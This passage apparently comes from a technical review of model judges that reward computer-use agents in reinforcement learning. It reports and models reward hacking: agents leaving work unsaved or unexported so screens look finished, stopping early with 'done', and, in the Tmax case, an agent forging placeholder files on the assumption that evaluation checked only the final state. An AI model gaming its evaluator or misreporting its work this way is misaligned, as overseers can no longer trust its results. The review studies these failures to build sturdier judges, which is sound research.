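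*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 1,106 expert-labelled rollouts from four web agents, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 33%. On the same tasks, the judges accepted more failures as successes from the strongest agent than from the weakest, although none of the agents had been trained against the judges. This does not prove that greater ability causes more false acceptances, because the analysis was exploratory and covered only four agents, and a comparison across tasks suggested the opposite.

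If the pattern is real, an agent that improves without exploiting the judge could still produce some unconfirmed gain. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could delete the agent's success claims from the failed rollouts that the judge accepted, then have the judge score them again. Near misses should mostly keep their positive verdicts. If the agent makes such claims more often during training and a growing share of verdicts depends on them, that would be good evidence that it has learned to use them.

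### Tasks that need a written answer

For some tasks, the judge has to read the agent's answer. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, no screenshot shows whether the agent reported it correctly. In ZeroGUI's results on AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, success rose by 2.8 points on tasks that change something on the phone, but by only 1.8 points when tasks that need a written answer were included. The answer tasks must therefore have improved by less than 1.8 points, if at all. This is what one would expect if the judge never read the answers, but the evidence is weak because repeated tests varied by about 2 points.

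*WebGym* (2026) keeps the agent's answer, but its judge lists every factual claim in it and looks for each one in the screenshots. If any claim is missing from the screenshots, the rollout fails. The judge's prompt also warns that the agent may well have made something up.

This kind of checking can catch errors that people would overlook. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. The agent opened the right paper, whose abstract gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure, but reported 6.2%. The answer looked well researched, and only a comparison with the page revealed the mistake.

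Under this rule, a strict judge would reject some good answers, such as a true report that "no cheaper flight is available," because no single screenshot can confirm them. A claim can also match the screen without answering the question, as when the agent reports the correct price of the wrong flight.

For tasks that only change something on the computer, a judge may not need the agent's words. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* trained a judge that receives only the instruction and a video of the screen, and it reached 84.7% accuracy and 87.7% recall. An agent can't get a reward from such a judge by saying it has finished, although it still controls most of what appears in the video.

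## Screens that look finished, and judges that inspect the machine

Even if the judge never reads the agent's words, the agent controls the screen, which can show finished work that was never saved to the file or applied to the setting the task was about. Some newer judges therefore inspect the machine after the agent stops. On recorded rollouts, these judges are usually more accurate than passive judges, which only read the record. But much of the gain comes from recognising real successes, and none of the training runs with these judges measured whether the agent was learning to produce convincing screens.

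### Work that exists only on the screen

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, give three examples in which every screenshot looks right but a rule-based check fails the attempt:

- A program types the correct formula into a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet, then closes the window before saving. The file on the disk does not contain the formula.
- A program edits an image in GIMP but never exports it. The editor shows the new image, while the file named in the task is missing or unchanged.
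- A program adds a bookmark in Chrome, but the bookmark does not persist. The check looks for it in the browser's bookmarks and finds nothing.

Suh and colleagues don't report how often each of these happens. In a small sample of 16 confirmed failures on OSWorld, 6 were never visible on the screen. All 6 happened inside scripts, because this project's agents can run code as well as click. An agent that only clicks would probably have fewer invisible failures.

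In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 321 desktop rollouts by the evidence needed to judge them. The screen was typically enough for only 40, while 192 required looking inside a generated file and 89 depended on a setting or other hidden state. The team chose tasks that emphasise cases where the screen is not enough, so these proportions may not be typical of desktop work.

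The mismatch can also make a success look like a failure. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window kept showing the old values. A judge working from screenshots rejected the rollout, although the file was correct.

### Why training could favour skipping the last step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to edit an image in GIMP and export it. Exporting takes four more actions, each of which works 95% of the time, so all four work 81% of the time. The judge reads only screenshots. It accepts 90% of rollouts that show the edited image and no error, whether or not the agent exported the file. It rejects any export that visibly goes wrong.

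An agent that stops at the edited image then earns a reward 90% of the time, while one that tries to export earns it 73% of the time. If half the rollouts do each, the average reward is about 0.82. GRPO will encourage stopping, which earns about 0.08 more than the average, and discourage exporting, which earns about 0.08 less. Skipping the export earns more on average because the judge cannot detect the omission and every extra action is another chance to fail.

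Exporting becomes the better choice for the agent once the judge checks the disk for the exported file in more than about 19% of the rollouts that skip the export. A careful passive judge might also notice that no export dialog ever appeared, so the example is pessimistic.

None of these studies observed a GUI agent learning such a shortcut. Suh and colleagues' system could not have shown an agent learning one through reinforcement, because it trains no weights. Instead, a coding model revises a program after the judges find a fault. The closest case is the nut-assembly agent in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, described earlier, which learned to collect rewards its judge gave before the assembly was complete.

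Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained GUI agents with a judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot, which should make the shortcut most tempting. When the researchers corrected the rewards for the judge's error rates, success still rose by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agents, 5.1 points more than with uncorrected rewards. However, this correction treats the judge's errors as noise, and no adjustment to the verdict can distinguish a saved file from an unsaved one if both produce the same final screenshot.

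### A judge with read-only access

Suh and colleagues use one judge for the machine and another for the record of the attempt.

The task-completion judge runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the instruction, and the submitted answer if the task asks for one, but no record of the attempt. It breaks the goal into conditions and tests them on the live machine by running shell commands, reading files, querying application databases and taking screenshots. It opens databases in read-only mode, and a filter blocks shell commands known to make changes. The judge has 30 tool calls and five minutes to return success or failure, or abstain.

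The step-level judge uses two models to evaluate the record of a run. The first describes what changed between consecutive screenshots, without being given the task or the purpose of the action. This matters because a model told that the agent meant to save a file may report a save that never happened. The second compares the descriptions with the task and the program's code, gives a verdict and identifies the first step that went wrong.

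A rollout passes only if both judges accept it, and an abstention counts as a failure. However, if an initial model call finds that no lasting change on the machine could show whether the task succeeded, the system skips the inspection and uses only the step-level judge's verdict.

On OSWorld, the combination rejected 88% of the unreliable programs built with GPT-5.6 Terra and 69% of those built with Claude Opus 5, but it accepted only 40% and 35% of the reliable ones, meaning those that passed the rule-based check in all three runs. The judges appear less strict on individual runs than these figures suggest, because a program had to pass them five times in a row. If verdicts were independent, accepting 83% of successful runs would produce the 40% figure.

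The team did not compare these judges with a passive one. An annotator reviewed 19 rollouts that the task-completion judge had rejected and agreed with 16 of the rejections. The sample contains no accepted rollouts, so it cannot show how often the judge accepts a failed rollout.

The feedback did help the coding model. With Opus 5, the share of OSWorld tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.2% for programs built without revision to 72.0% for programs revised using the judges' feedback and further attempts by an agent. With Terra, it rose from 47.1% to 50.4%.

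Suh and colleagues don't give a price per verdict, but we can calculate a lower bound from their test on OSWorld-V2. The tasks in that set are much longer, and the task-completion judge had twice its usual number of tool calls. Building a program cost $8.20 per task in model calls, and 30% of that went to the model behind the judge. With at most 15 judged rollouts per task, each verdict cost at least $0.16 on average.

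### ProRe sends a second agent to look

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, designed a judge for phones, where a judge often has no access to files or application databases. It divides the work between a general-purpose model, called the reasoner, and an evaluator agent that can operate a phone. If the task is to take two photos, the judging proceeds as follows:

1. The reasoner works out what should be true afterwards, which is that the gallery contains two new photos. It writes a checking task: find the newly taken photos.
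2. After the first agent stops, the evaluator agent carries out the checking task on the same phone.
3. The evaluator agent summarises the first agent's rollout and its own findings as short claims.
4. The reasoner decides which claims confirm or contradict each other and returns a verdict.

This approach relies on checking a task being easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, the evaluator agent completed 66.7% of checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of tasks that required it to carry something out in an average of 14.7 steps. The evaluator can inspect only what the phone's interface displays.

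On AndroidWorld rollouts from three agents, ProRe's average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best passive judge. It led by 1.5 points on AndroidLab and 3.0 on MobileAgentBench, two other phone benchmarks. One of the three agents succeeded on only 7.9% of tasks, so a judge that rejected all its rollouts would have been 92.1% accurate. ProRe was 96.5% accurate on that agent's rollouts.

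In an ablation of ProRe, the judge without probing wrongly accepted 7.7% of all rollouts and missed successes in another 3.4%. The standard version of ProRe reduced false successes to 3.4% and left missed successes unchanged. The test appears to have used about 116 rollouts, so false successes fell from roughly nine to four. Probing with a generic question instead of a planned one reduced false successes further, to 2.6%, but raised missed successes to 7.9%. The evaluator may have missed these successes because it failed to find evidence that was there.

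Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. They used ProRe to decide when an agent should retry a task, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. Each verdict cost about $0.06. At that price, judging the run in Sun and colleagues' cost estimate would cost about $3,100, somewhat less than with Claude Opus 4.8 but about 45 times as much as with their small trained judge. The published breakdown of ProRe's costs doesn't list a cost for the extra time on the phone.

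### VAGEN reads the record first

*Agentic Reward Modeling* introduces VAGEN, a judge that inspects the machine only when the record leaves the outcome unclear. First, a language model reduces the agent's commentary to a list of what appeared on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans. A verifier agent receives this list, the task and the last screenshot. If these are enough, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it requests earlier screenshots, and if it still can't decide, it runs shell commands or Python code or operates the interface itself. On Android it has no shell or Python.

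In one task, an agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. The verifier found no proof in the earlier screenshots, so it reopened the panel. The switch was still off, and shell commands confirmed the failure.

The table compares judges on human-labeled OSWorld rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the judges ran on the same model. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

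| Judge | Evidence | Accuracy (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidGen | All actions, last screenshot | 80.2 | 77.0 | 12 |
| FullTrajEval | All actions, last 15 screenshots | 84.7 | 89.5 | 24 |
| ProRe | Rollout and probing | 87.3 | 90.8 | 19 |
| VAGEN | Rollout, probing if needed | 92.9 | 95.2 | 11 |

VAGEN was the most accurate, and much of its advantage comes from its access to the machine. Without the tools that interact with the machine, its accuracy against the rule-based checks fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as FullTrajEval's 78.1%. Removing only mouse and keyboard control lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and removing only the shell and Python lowered it by 1.1.

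Training with VAGEN as the judge also produced the best result in the GRPO experiment described earlier, a success rate of 34.3%. ProRe came second with 30.5%. With 361 test tasks, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The paper doesn't compare judged and checked pass rates over the run, so the unconfirmed gain can't be calculated for either judge.

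Inspection makes each verdict slow. On the rollouts in the table, VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to judge an attempt, while the agent took 28.5 to make one. VAGEN processed 11.9 screenshots and wrote about 1,200 tokens per verdict, compared with 24.2 screenshots and 1,900 tokens for ProRe.

The benefit also depends on the model. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested VAGEN on a model with 4 billion parameters. VAGEN's accuracy on OSWorld was 65.3%, below the 71.5% of ZeroGUI's passive judge on the same model. The team then trained a judge of the same size to choose what to check and when to stop, while a separate model carried out the checks. This judge reached 82.0%, compared with 74.1% when it could not inspect the machine.

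### Fewer false successes or fewer missed ones?

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that inspection may not do much to reduce false successes, the errors that matter most for reward hacking. Their judge, which can use shell commands, application tools and the interface, was 86.9% accurate, compared with 78.8% for the best passive judge. It missed 34 successes, while the passive judge missed 59, but it accepted almost as many failures (8, compared with 9).

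The VAGEN table shows a similar pattern. AndroidGen, a passive judge, accepted about the same small share of failures as VAGEN but missed far more successes. ProRe's ablation instead showed fewer false successes and no change in missed ones.

The likely explanation is that the passive judges differed in strictness. A strict passive judge already rejects work it cannot confirm, so inspection mostly helps it recognise successes. A lenient one accepts such work, so inspection mostly helps it catch failures. In both cases, inspection weakens the usual trade-off between precision and recall.

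Shi and colleagues also trained agents with their judge. The agents reached 34.0% success on OSWorld, compared with 34.9% when rule-based checks supplied the reward for the same tasks. This small gap makes severe reward hacking unlikely, but the agents could still have learned to fool the judge on a few tasks.

### Rollouts that nobody inspects

A judge that decides when to inspect the machine can misjudge when it needs to. When Wang and colleagues' trained judge supplied the reward for a GUI agent, it tried to inspect the machine in only 4.28% of rollouts. That rate is well below the 19% needed in the GIMP example, although the judge directs its checks at doubtful cases and might inspect more often when an export is missing.

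The judge's own training explains some of this restraint. It received a reward of 1.0 for a correct verdict without inspection and 0.7 for a correct one with it. A wrong verdict earned −0.7 without inspection and −0.3 with it. If the judge is right with probability p before looking, giving a verdict at once has an expected reward of

p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

Even an inspection that always revealed the truth would earn the judge only 0.7, so the judge does better by skipping it whenever p is above about 82%. Skipping inspections saves a lot of computation, but an agent that learns to produce a convincing screen raises the judge's confidence and so makes an inspection less likely.

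During the agent's training, the judge agreed with the rule-based checks on 81.4% of rollouts. At most 5 points of the remaining 18.6 were successes the judge missed or verdicts left unresolved, so in at least 13% of rollouts the judge accepted an attempt that the check rejected. The check may have been wrong in some of these cases, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether the share of such rollouts grew.

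The share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of four attempts still rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, a gain of 9 tasks out of 280. ZeroGUI's judge produced a gain of 4.

### State that the judge cannot reach

Even a judge that always inspects the machine cannot get some evidence. On a live shopping site, for example, it can view only the pages available to the user. Evidence can also disappear. If the task is to move a file back to its original location, the machine may no longer show where that was. Suh and colleagues' task-completion judge abstains in such cases, which is safe against reward hacking but can penalise honest work. When their system skips the inspection, the verdict depends on the record alone, as with a passive judge.

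### Files that mislead the judge

Suh and colleagues found that their task-completion judge relies more on saved files, which can be out of date, than on the running application. In one case, a program had correctly starred an email, but the judge read the mail file before the application had written the change. OSWorld's rule-based checks can avoid some of these errors by saving a file or reopening an application before reading the result, which a judge with strictly read-only access cannot do.

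These errors rejected real successes, but an agent could exploit the same trust by writing the expected file without doing the work. *Tmax* (2026) reports a similar case in which a terminal agent, after reinforcement learning, accidentally deleted the documents from which it had to extract invoice data. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The attempt scored 0 and was one of only two clear cases in a light review. Training could reinforce file forgery if an agent already does it occasionally, but this case does not show that training taught the agent to do it.

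Inspection can sometimes expose such substitutions. One of Suh and colleagues' programs had to copy network speeds from a web page but took them from a command-line tool. The rule-based check accepted the output because the file listed the right three measures. The task-completion judge rejected it, and the annotator agreed with the judge.

### Checks that change what they measure

A judge can alter the machine by opening menus, closing dialogs or running commands. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only one judging attempt for each final state. Suh and colleagues' filter provides some protection, but it can block only the commands its designers anticipated. *Agentic Reward Modeling* recommends running the verifier in a sandbox with limited permissions, because the verifier could accidentally delete files or change settings.

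Shi and colleagues' benchmark shows how such changes can distort measurements of a judge's accuracy. They replayed the same recorded actions for every judge and ran the rule-based check after the judge had finished. The check counted 171 successes for the passive judges but 152 for the interactive judge on GPT-5.5. Replays can differ for other reasons, so the judge may not have caused all 19 lost successes. But if the judge damaged a correct file and then rejected the rollout, this procedure would count the rejection as accurate.

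The opposite error would matter more for training. A judge might save an open document while inspecting the machine, then accept the rollout because the file is correct. The agent would be rewarded for work the judge had finished, and a rule-based check run afterwards would also pass it. Wang and colleagues avoid this when training their judge by recording the check's result before any inspection begins.

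## Episodes that end too early

Most GUI agents end each episode themselves by choosing an action called "done" or "complete". Even a judge that inspects the machine can check only the state the agent left it in. If episodes get shorter during training, the agent may have become more efficient or stopped doing part of the task.

The clearest published case of an agent learning to stop early comes from a simulator where a program computed the reward. The case shows that the incentive to stop early is real, but not that an agent deceived a model judge.

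### Why training reinforces "done"

In many projects an agent can earn a reward only if it ends the episode itself, so every rewarded rollout contains the action "done". Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, and it finishes twice, stops too early twice and runs out of steps four times. An accurate judge accepts only the two successes, so the average reward is 0.25. The four rollouts with "done" average 0.5 and the other four average 0. GRPO therefore encourages "done" overall, although the agent used it too early half the time.

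The two premature stops in the same group earned less than average, so training on the group also discourages them. An agent that can tell a finished screen from an unfinished one will learn to use "done" only when it has finished, but one that can't will use "done" more often. Some early stopping can therefore appear even if the judge makes no mistakes, and a judge that accepts premature stops makes it worse.

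Models may also start training with a habit of stopping too soon. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as embodied agents, which move around an environment and handle objects. For each model, 65% to 88% of its false reports of success came when it had made no progress. This matters because, in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models learned a rewarded pattern more easily if they already produced it often.

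### When a judge might accept an unfinished task

An agent that stops before making any progress should rarely fool a judge that pays attention to the screenshots. Stopping near the end is more dangerous, because Sun and colleagues found that every judge's most common mistake was accepting incomplete tasks. Stopping early can also hide a late error message, as in the travel-claim example.

Some sensible instructions can lead judges to reward early stops. The prompt in Li and colleagues' OS-Themis lets the judge accept a rollout with no operations if the evidence proves that the required state already existed and that the agent recognised this. This is correct when the task is to turn on Wi-Fi and it is already on. But if the judge wrongly concludes from the first screen that Wi-Fi is on, it rewards the agent for doing nothing.

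The prompt also includes an instruction not to reject a task only because the agent skipped a final check. If every earlier step was sound but the goal is unmet, the judge should attribute the failure to the decision to stop. That diagnosis is useful, but the agent doesn't receive it, because the reward is a single 1 or 0 for the whole rollout.

### A run whose output shrank as its reward rose

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) presents a simulator in which icons on each screen lead to other screens. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has to get from one screen to another using only two actions, "click" and "complete". In one run of multi-turn reinforcement learning, the average length of its output fell sharply early in training while its reward rose quickly. According to the team, the agent chose "complete" too early or too often instead of learning which icons to click.

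The paper defines the reward for multi-turn training as 1 if the agent reaches the target screen and 0 otherwise. The simulator has a map of every screen, so a program can compute the reward exactly, and no model judged the rollouts.

This definition doesn't explain the hacking, because choosing "complete" on the wrong screen should earn nothing. The team attributes the hacking to a reward that depended mainly on the final turn's output. The hacked run may have used something closer to the project's single-turn reward, which scores one action out of 4. That reward automatically gives "complete" the point for accurate coordinates, and gives it another if the agent's explanation mentions the "target page", so a premature "complete" could score 2 or 3. This is a guess, but a program also computes the single-turn reward.

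The paper gives no success rate for the hacked run. If the reward had tested arrival exactly, an agent that had found shorter routes could have produced the same two curves. The diagnosis of hacking therefore depends on how the team saw the agent use "complete".

### OpenWebRL's episodes also got shorter

In Yang and colleagues' main OpenWebRL run, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average number of steps per episode fell from 14.0 to 8.9 over the first 80 iterations. Reward rose, as it had in the simulator, but this run also has a separate measure of success.

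| | GUI Exploration Lab, hacked run | OpenWebRL, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Rule | GPT-4.1 |
| Length | Output fell sharply | 14.0 to 8.9 steps |
| Training reward | Rose quickly | Rose |
| Separate success score | Not reported | 47.0% to 67.0% |

o4-mini, which had no part in the training, judged the agent's success on Online-Mind2Web before and after reinforcement learning. An agent that had only learned to stop sooner would probably not have gained 20 points. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the gain was largest on the hard tasks, which usually need the most steps.

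Episodes may also have become shorter for reasons other than reward hacking. For the first 90 iterations, the 15-step limit pushed the agent to finish in fewer steps. A single step can contain several browser actions, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter, and the agent may have learned to combine more of them. During training, it also wrote more often and at greater length about whether it had met each of the task's conditions. This would be unexpected if it had learned to stop without checking, though such text can be wrong.

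Even when average episode length falls and success rises, the agent may still be giving up too soon on a few tasks while finishing most others faster. Comparing the lengths of successful and failed episodes on the same tasks would help to detect this.

### Has a model judge caused early stopping?

None of the 2026 studies discussed here measured a GUI agent learning to stop early because a model judge accepted unfinished work. The evidence that this happens is therefore weak, even though the incentive is clear.

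In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing this problem. They trained phone agents with a vision-language model that judged the final screenshots, and they write that agents with sparse rewards often learn to "give up" early on difficult tasks. They give this as a general reason for adding a penalty and don't report how often it happens. Giving up also differs from fooling the judge, because a judge that recognises the failure gives no reward.

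UI-TARS-2 took fewer steps on its general web tasks as its reward from a model judge rose. ByteDance interprets this as greater efficiency. The agent's OSWorld score kept improving when the team allowed it more steps, so training had not simply taught it to stop after a few.

Wan and colleagues scored their rollouts with both a judge and a rule, which may allow a better test. If early stopping contributed to CUAJudge's large unconfirmed gain, the rollouts that the judge accepted and the rule rejected should have become unusually short during training.

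### Taking the "done" action away

GUI Exploration Lab removed the effect by training mostly on "click" actions. Output length then stayed stable, and reward rose more gradually.

This works in a simulator because a program can detect when the agent has reached its goal. On tasks that need a model judge, the judge would have to decide after every step whether to end the episode, which takes a lot of compute and creates many chances for error. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of accepting each unfinished screen as complete, it would end 54% of 15-step episodes too early.

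An agent with less practice at stopping may also be worse at recognising when it has finished. When the team tested an agent on screenshots from real software, it chose "complete" in 96% of the 230 cases where that was correct, but an agent that always chose "complete" would have scored 100% on those cases. The tested agent was right on only 64% of the 971 screenshots that called for a click, and the paper doesn't report how many of the errors were premature stops.

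*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports early stopping without any reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on short demonstrations of single skills, such as setting a filter with a slider, a small web agent's median episode fell from 18 steps to 9. Removing the "done" steps from the training data ended the early stopping, but the agent did not succeed more often and its answers got worse. This suggests that stopping too soon was not the main reason it failed, and that it had learned something useful from the "done" examples.

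The paper's final system leaves the decision to stop to a planner, which is an untrained copy of the base model. The planner gives one short instruction at a time, and the trained agent has at most 15 actions to carry it out. Success on full tasks rose by 19.4 points on websites that were not in the training data. A similar division of work might help in reinforcement learning, because training cannot reinforce saying "done" in a planner whose weights never change. The trained agent could still learn to produce screens that mislead the planner.

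### Rewards that depend on length

Shi, Yu and colleagues penalise rollouts that end early without completing the task. The penalty is

β × (1 − steps taken / step limit)

where β sets its maximum size. For successful rollouts they use an efficiency factor, e^(−λ × steps taken), kept between a minimum and a maximum, so that faster successes earn more.

The reward can be hacked because the judge decides which rollouts count as successful. If it accepts a rollout that stopped too early, the agent avoids the penalty and collects the speed bonus.

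As an invented example, suppose the step limit is 20, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.05. The agent can stop after 6 steps with the task half done, or continue to step 12 and succeed 60% of the time. The judge is always right about the longer rollouts but sometimes accepts the half-finished ones. The table shows how often it would have to accept them for stopping early to give a higher average reward.

| Reward | Average reward for continuing | Acceptance rate above which stopping pays |
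|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| With the penalty | 0.52 | 64% |
| With the penalty and the efficiency factor | 0.25 | 55% |

The penalty makes early stopping slightly less attractive, and doubling it would raise the 64% to only 67%. Adding the efficiency factor makes early stopping more attractive than under the plain reward. The penalty should work better against agents that give up openly, since an accurate judge will reject those rollouts.

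Other projects also reward speed. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes a judge-scored reward for phone agents that includes an added term, the number of necessary steps divided by the number taken. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the final reward by a factor that shrinks with each step. Their formal list of actions has no "done", so it is unclear whether their agents could benefit from stopping early.

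A penalty for stopping early can also punish agents that are right to stop. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) argues that an agent should stop and report the conflict when an instruction contradicts itself or doesn't match the screen. Under the formula above, an agent that does this at step 2 receives a larger penalty than one that continues aimlessly until step 19, unless the judge accepts the report as a success.

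*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes a method that ranks failed rollouts by how many steps they take after departing from a successful one. In one example, a rollout that stops immediately after the mistake counts as a less serious failure than one that continues with two more useless actions. This discourages useless actions, but it also makes quitting the better choice for an agent that might have recovered.

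Step limits during training can also push an agent to finish early. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their web agent with a limit of 10 steps and another with a limit of 15, then tested both with a limit of 30. The 10-step version scored 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.3% on DeepShop, while the 15-step version scored 65.0% and 63.3%. Each difference is only about one standard error, but both are in the direction we would expect if short training episodes taught the agent to finish too soon or gave it too little practice with long tasks.

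ByteDance used format rewards and length penalties in some of UI-TARS-2's training to discourage the agent from stopping too soon or continuing forever. It reports no run without them, so their effect is unknown. A format reward can require a properly written final answer, but it cannot verify that the work is finished. It also has little effect on training once the agent has learned the format. In GUI Exploration Lab's single-turn training, the average format score reached 0.95 early, which left little difference between rollouts for GRPO to reinforce.

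### Requiring evidence before "done"

An agent could instead be required to show that it has finished before the episode can end. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a system that does this at inference time. The system first turns the instruction into a list of criteria that can be checked on the screen. Before stopping, the agent must confirm that every criterion holds and that the screen is no longer changing. A separate model then compares the original instruction with the current screen and recent steps, and the episode ends only if that model judges the task complete. This second check is meant to catch requirements that the list omits.

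Waiting for the screen to settle would catch some late error messages, but not an unsaved file. The separate model also gives a reason for each rejection, which helps an agent that is trying to complete the task find what is missing. If developers used the same procedure in training, an agent could learn to keep proposing "done" with slightly different evidence until the model accepted it. Limiting the number of proposals would reduce this risk, but it would also end some episodes in which the agent was still making progress.

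SmartSnap, a method that Hu and colleagues describe in their survey, trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove it completed the task. The judge examines only those screenshots, which reduces the computation needed for judging. But the agent chooses the evidence, so it can leave out the screen that shows the failure. For the budget task, a screenshot of the finished column would prove little. A screenshot taken after closing and reopening the file would be much better evidence, because the new column would appear only if the agent had saved it.

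## Freezing the judge or retraining it as the agent changes

A stricter judge, or a check before the agent may say "done", can stop tricks that developers anticipated, but the agent may discover others partway through training. Developers can respond with a refreshed judge, which they retrain or revise using the agent's recent rollouts. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and prompt for the whole run.

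A frozen judge applies the same standard at step 10 and at step 500, so its scores remain comparable. But as the agent changes, its rollouts become less like the ones developers tested the judge on. A retrained judge can learn to reject a new exploit, but each update changes what the agent is rewarded for, and retraining requires new labels that are more reliable than the judge's own verdicts. Experiments with text and image models suggest that retraining helps mainly when such labels are available. None of the GUI studies discussed here directly compares a frozen judge with a retrained one.

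### One new exploit, before and after retraining

Suppose an agent is learning to change settings in desktop programs. In a few rollouts, it fills in a settings window correctly but stops without clicking "Apply". The last screenshot shows the right values, so the judge accepts all of these rollouts. The judge also accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of other failures. The table uses invented numbers to compare 1,000 rollouts from the start of training with 1,000 from later on.

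| | Start, original judge | Later, original judge | Later, retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 360 of 400 | 405 of 450 | 387 of 450 |
| "Apply" exploits accepted | 20 of 20 | 250 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Other failures accepted | 29 of 580 | 15 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Judged pass rate | 41% | 67% | 43% |
| Precision | 88% | 60% | 91% |

The original judge's precision falls from 88% to 60% only because the mix of rollouts has changed. It judges each kind of rollout exactly as before. The judged pass rate rises by 26 points and the real success rate by 5, so the unconfirmed gain is 21 points.

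To correct the judge, developers could have people label 200 of the later rollouts that it accepted. About 75 of these would contain the exploit, compared with only about 10 in a sample of 200 accepted rollouts from the start of training. It is therefore easier to find the exploit and teach the judge to reject it after the exploit has spread.

In the last column, the retrained judge rejects 90% of the exploits but misses a few more real successes. The exploit used to earn an average reward of 1, more than the 0.90 for a real success. It now earns 0.10, well below the overall average of 0.43, so GRPO will discourage it.

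The judged pass rate also drops from 67% to 43% on the same rollouts. On a reward curve this would look like a collapse, although the agent is no worse than before. Developers can avoid the confusion by keeping the old judge and scoring the same rollouts with both versions at every update.

This depends on people labelling the 200 rollouts. If the judge labelled them itself, it would mark all 75 exploits as successes, and retraining would only teach it to keep accepting them.

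### Where the new labels come from

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining the reward model on reliable labels. They trained a small text model in four rounds. In each round, the small model answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger model, standing in for human annotators, chose the better of two answers. They retrained a reward model on these choices, then optimised the small model again. The gap between the reward and the larger model's scores tended to shrink over the rounds but never closed, and most of the improvement came in the first three.

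Two practical details also matter for GUI judges. Retraining on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them. In the settings example, this would mean keeping the old labelled rollouts so that the judge doesn't forget ordinary failures while learning about "Apply". Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, while restarting from the original model was more robust. Correcting the judge may therefore not remove a habit the agent has already learned.

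Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found much worse results when a judge supplied its own labels. They trained an image generator that also scores how well its pictures match the prompt, and compared its scores with those of three independent scoring models. With a frozen judge, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. They then refreshed the judge every 2,000 training steps using its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each refresh, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

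The two studies differ in much more than their labels, so they don't prove that labels explain the contrast, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that they do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the checker gave the same verdicts but every accepted answer were correct, training would proceed identically, so it's impossible to determine from the training record alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. That requires outside information about which accepted answers are correct, and a judge that labels its own training data adds none.

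A team with few reliable labels can also use them without retraining the judge. Chen and Pan froze their judge after 250 steps and let the independent models replace its score on about one image in 16. This gave better results than having an external judge score every image, on two benchmarks and with two generators. Part of the advantage came from the frozen judge's ability to score partly noisy versions of an image, which has no obvious equivalent for GUI agents.

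Chen and Pan also found that when the judge shared its trainable weights with the generator, training the generator changed the judge. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the judge's ability to rank the good ones higher fell from 0.81 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Projects that use one model as both agent and judge risk the same unintended change, which they can prevent by scoring with a saved copy of the weights.

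A stronger frozen judge may delay the need for these measures. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained text models with a weak verifier, performance peaked at step 200. With a stronger verifier, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint, though this verifier also gave credit that the reference panel rejected.

### WebRL's judge did not follow the agent

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of training a web agent with a learned judge, and a 2026 survey presents it as a case of refreshing. The researchers trained language models to operate websites by reading their HTML code instead of screenshots. After each training phase, GPT-4o wrote new tasks based on those the agent had failed, and the researchers kept 500 of suitable difficulty for the next phase.

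These new tasks had no rule-based checks, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge. It reads the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the last page, and the reward is 1 if the judge assigns a higher probability to "YES" than to "NO". The team trained it on 12,200 rollouts from tasks that did have rule-based checks, using the results of those checks as labels. The judge was right about 80% of the time, both on the benchmark's test tasks and on 100 human-labelled rollouts, compared with a little over 70% for GPT-4.

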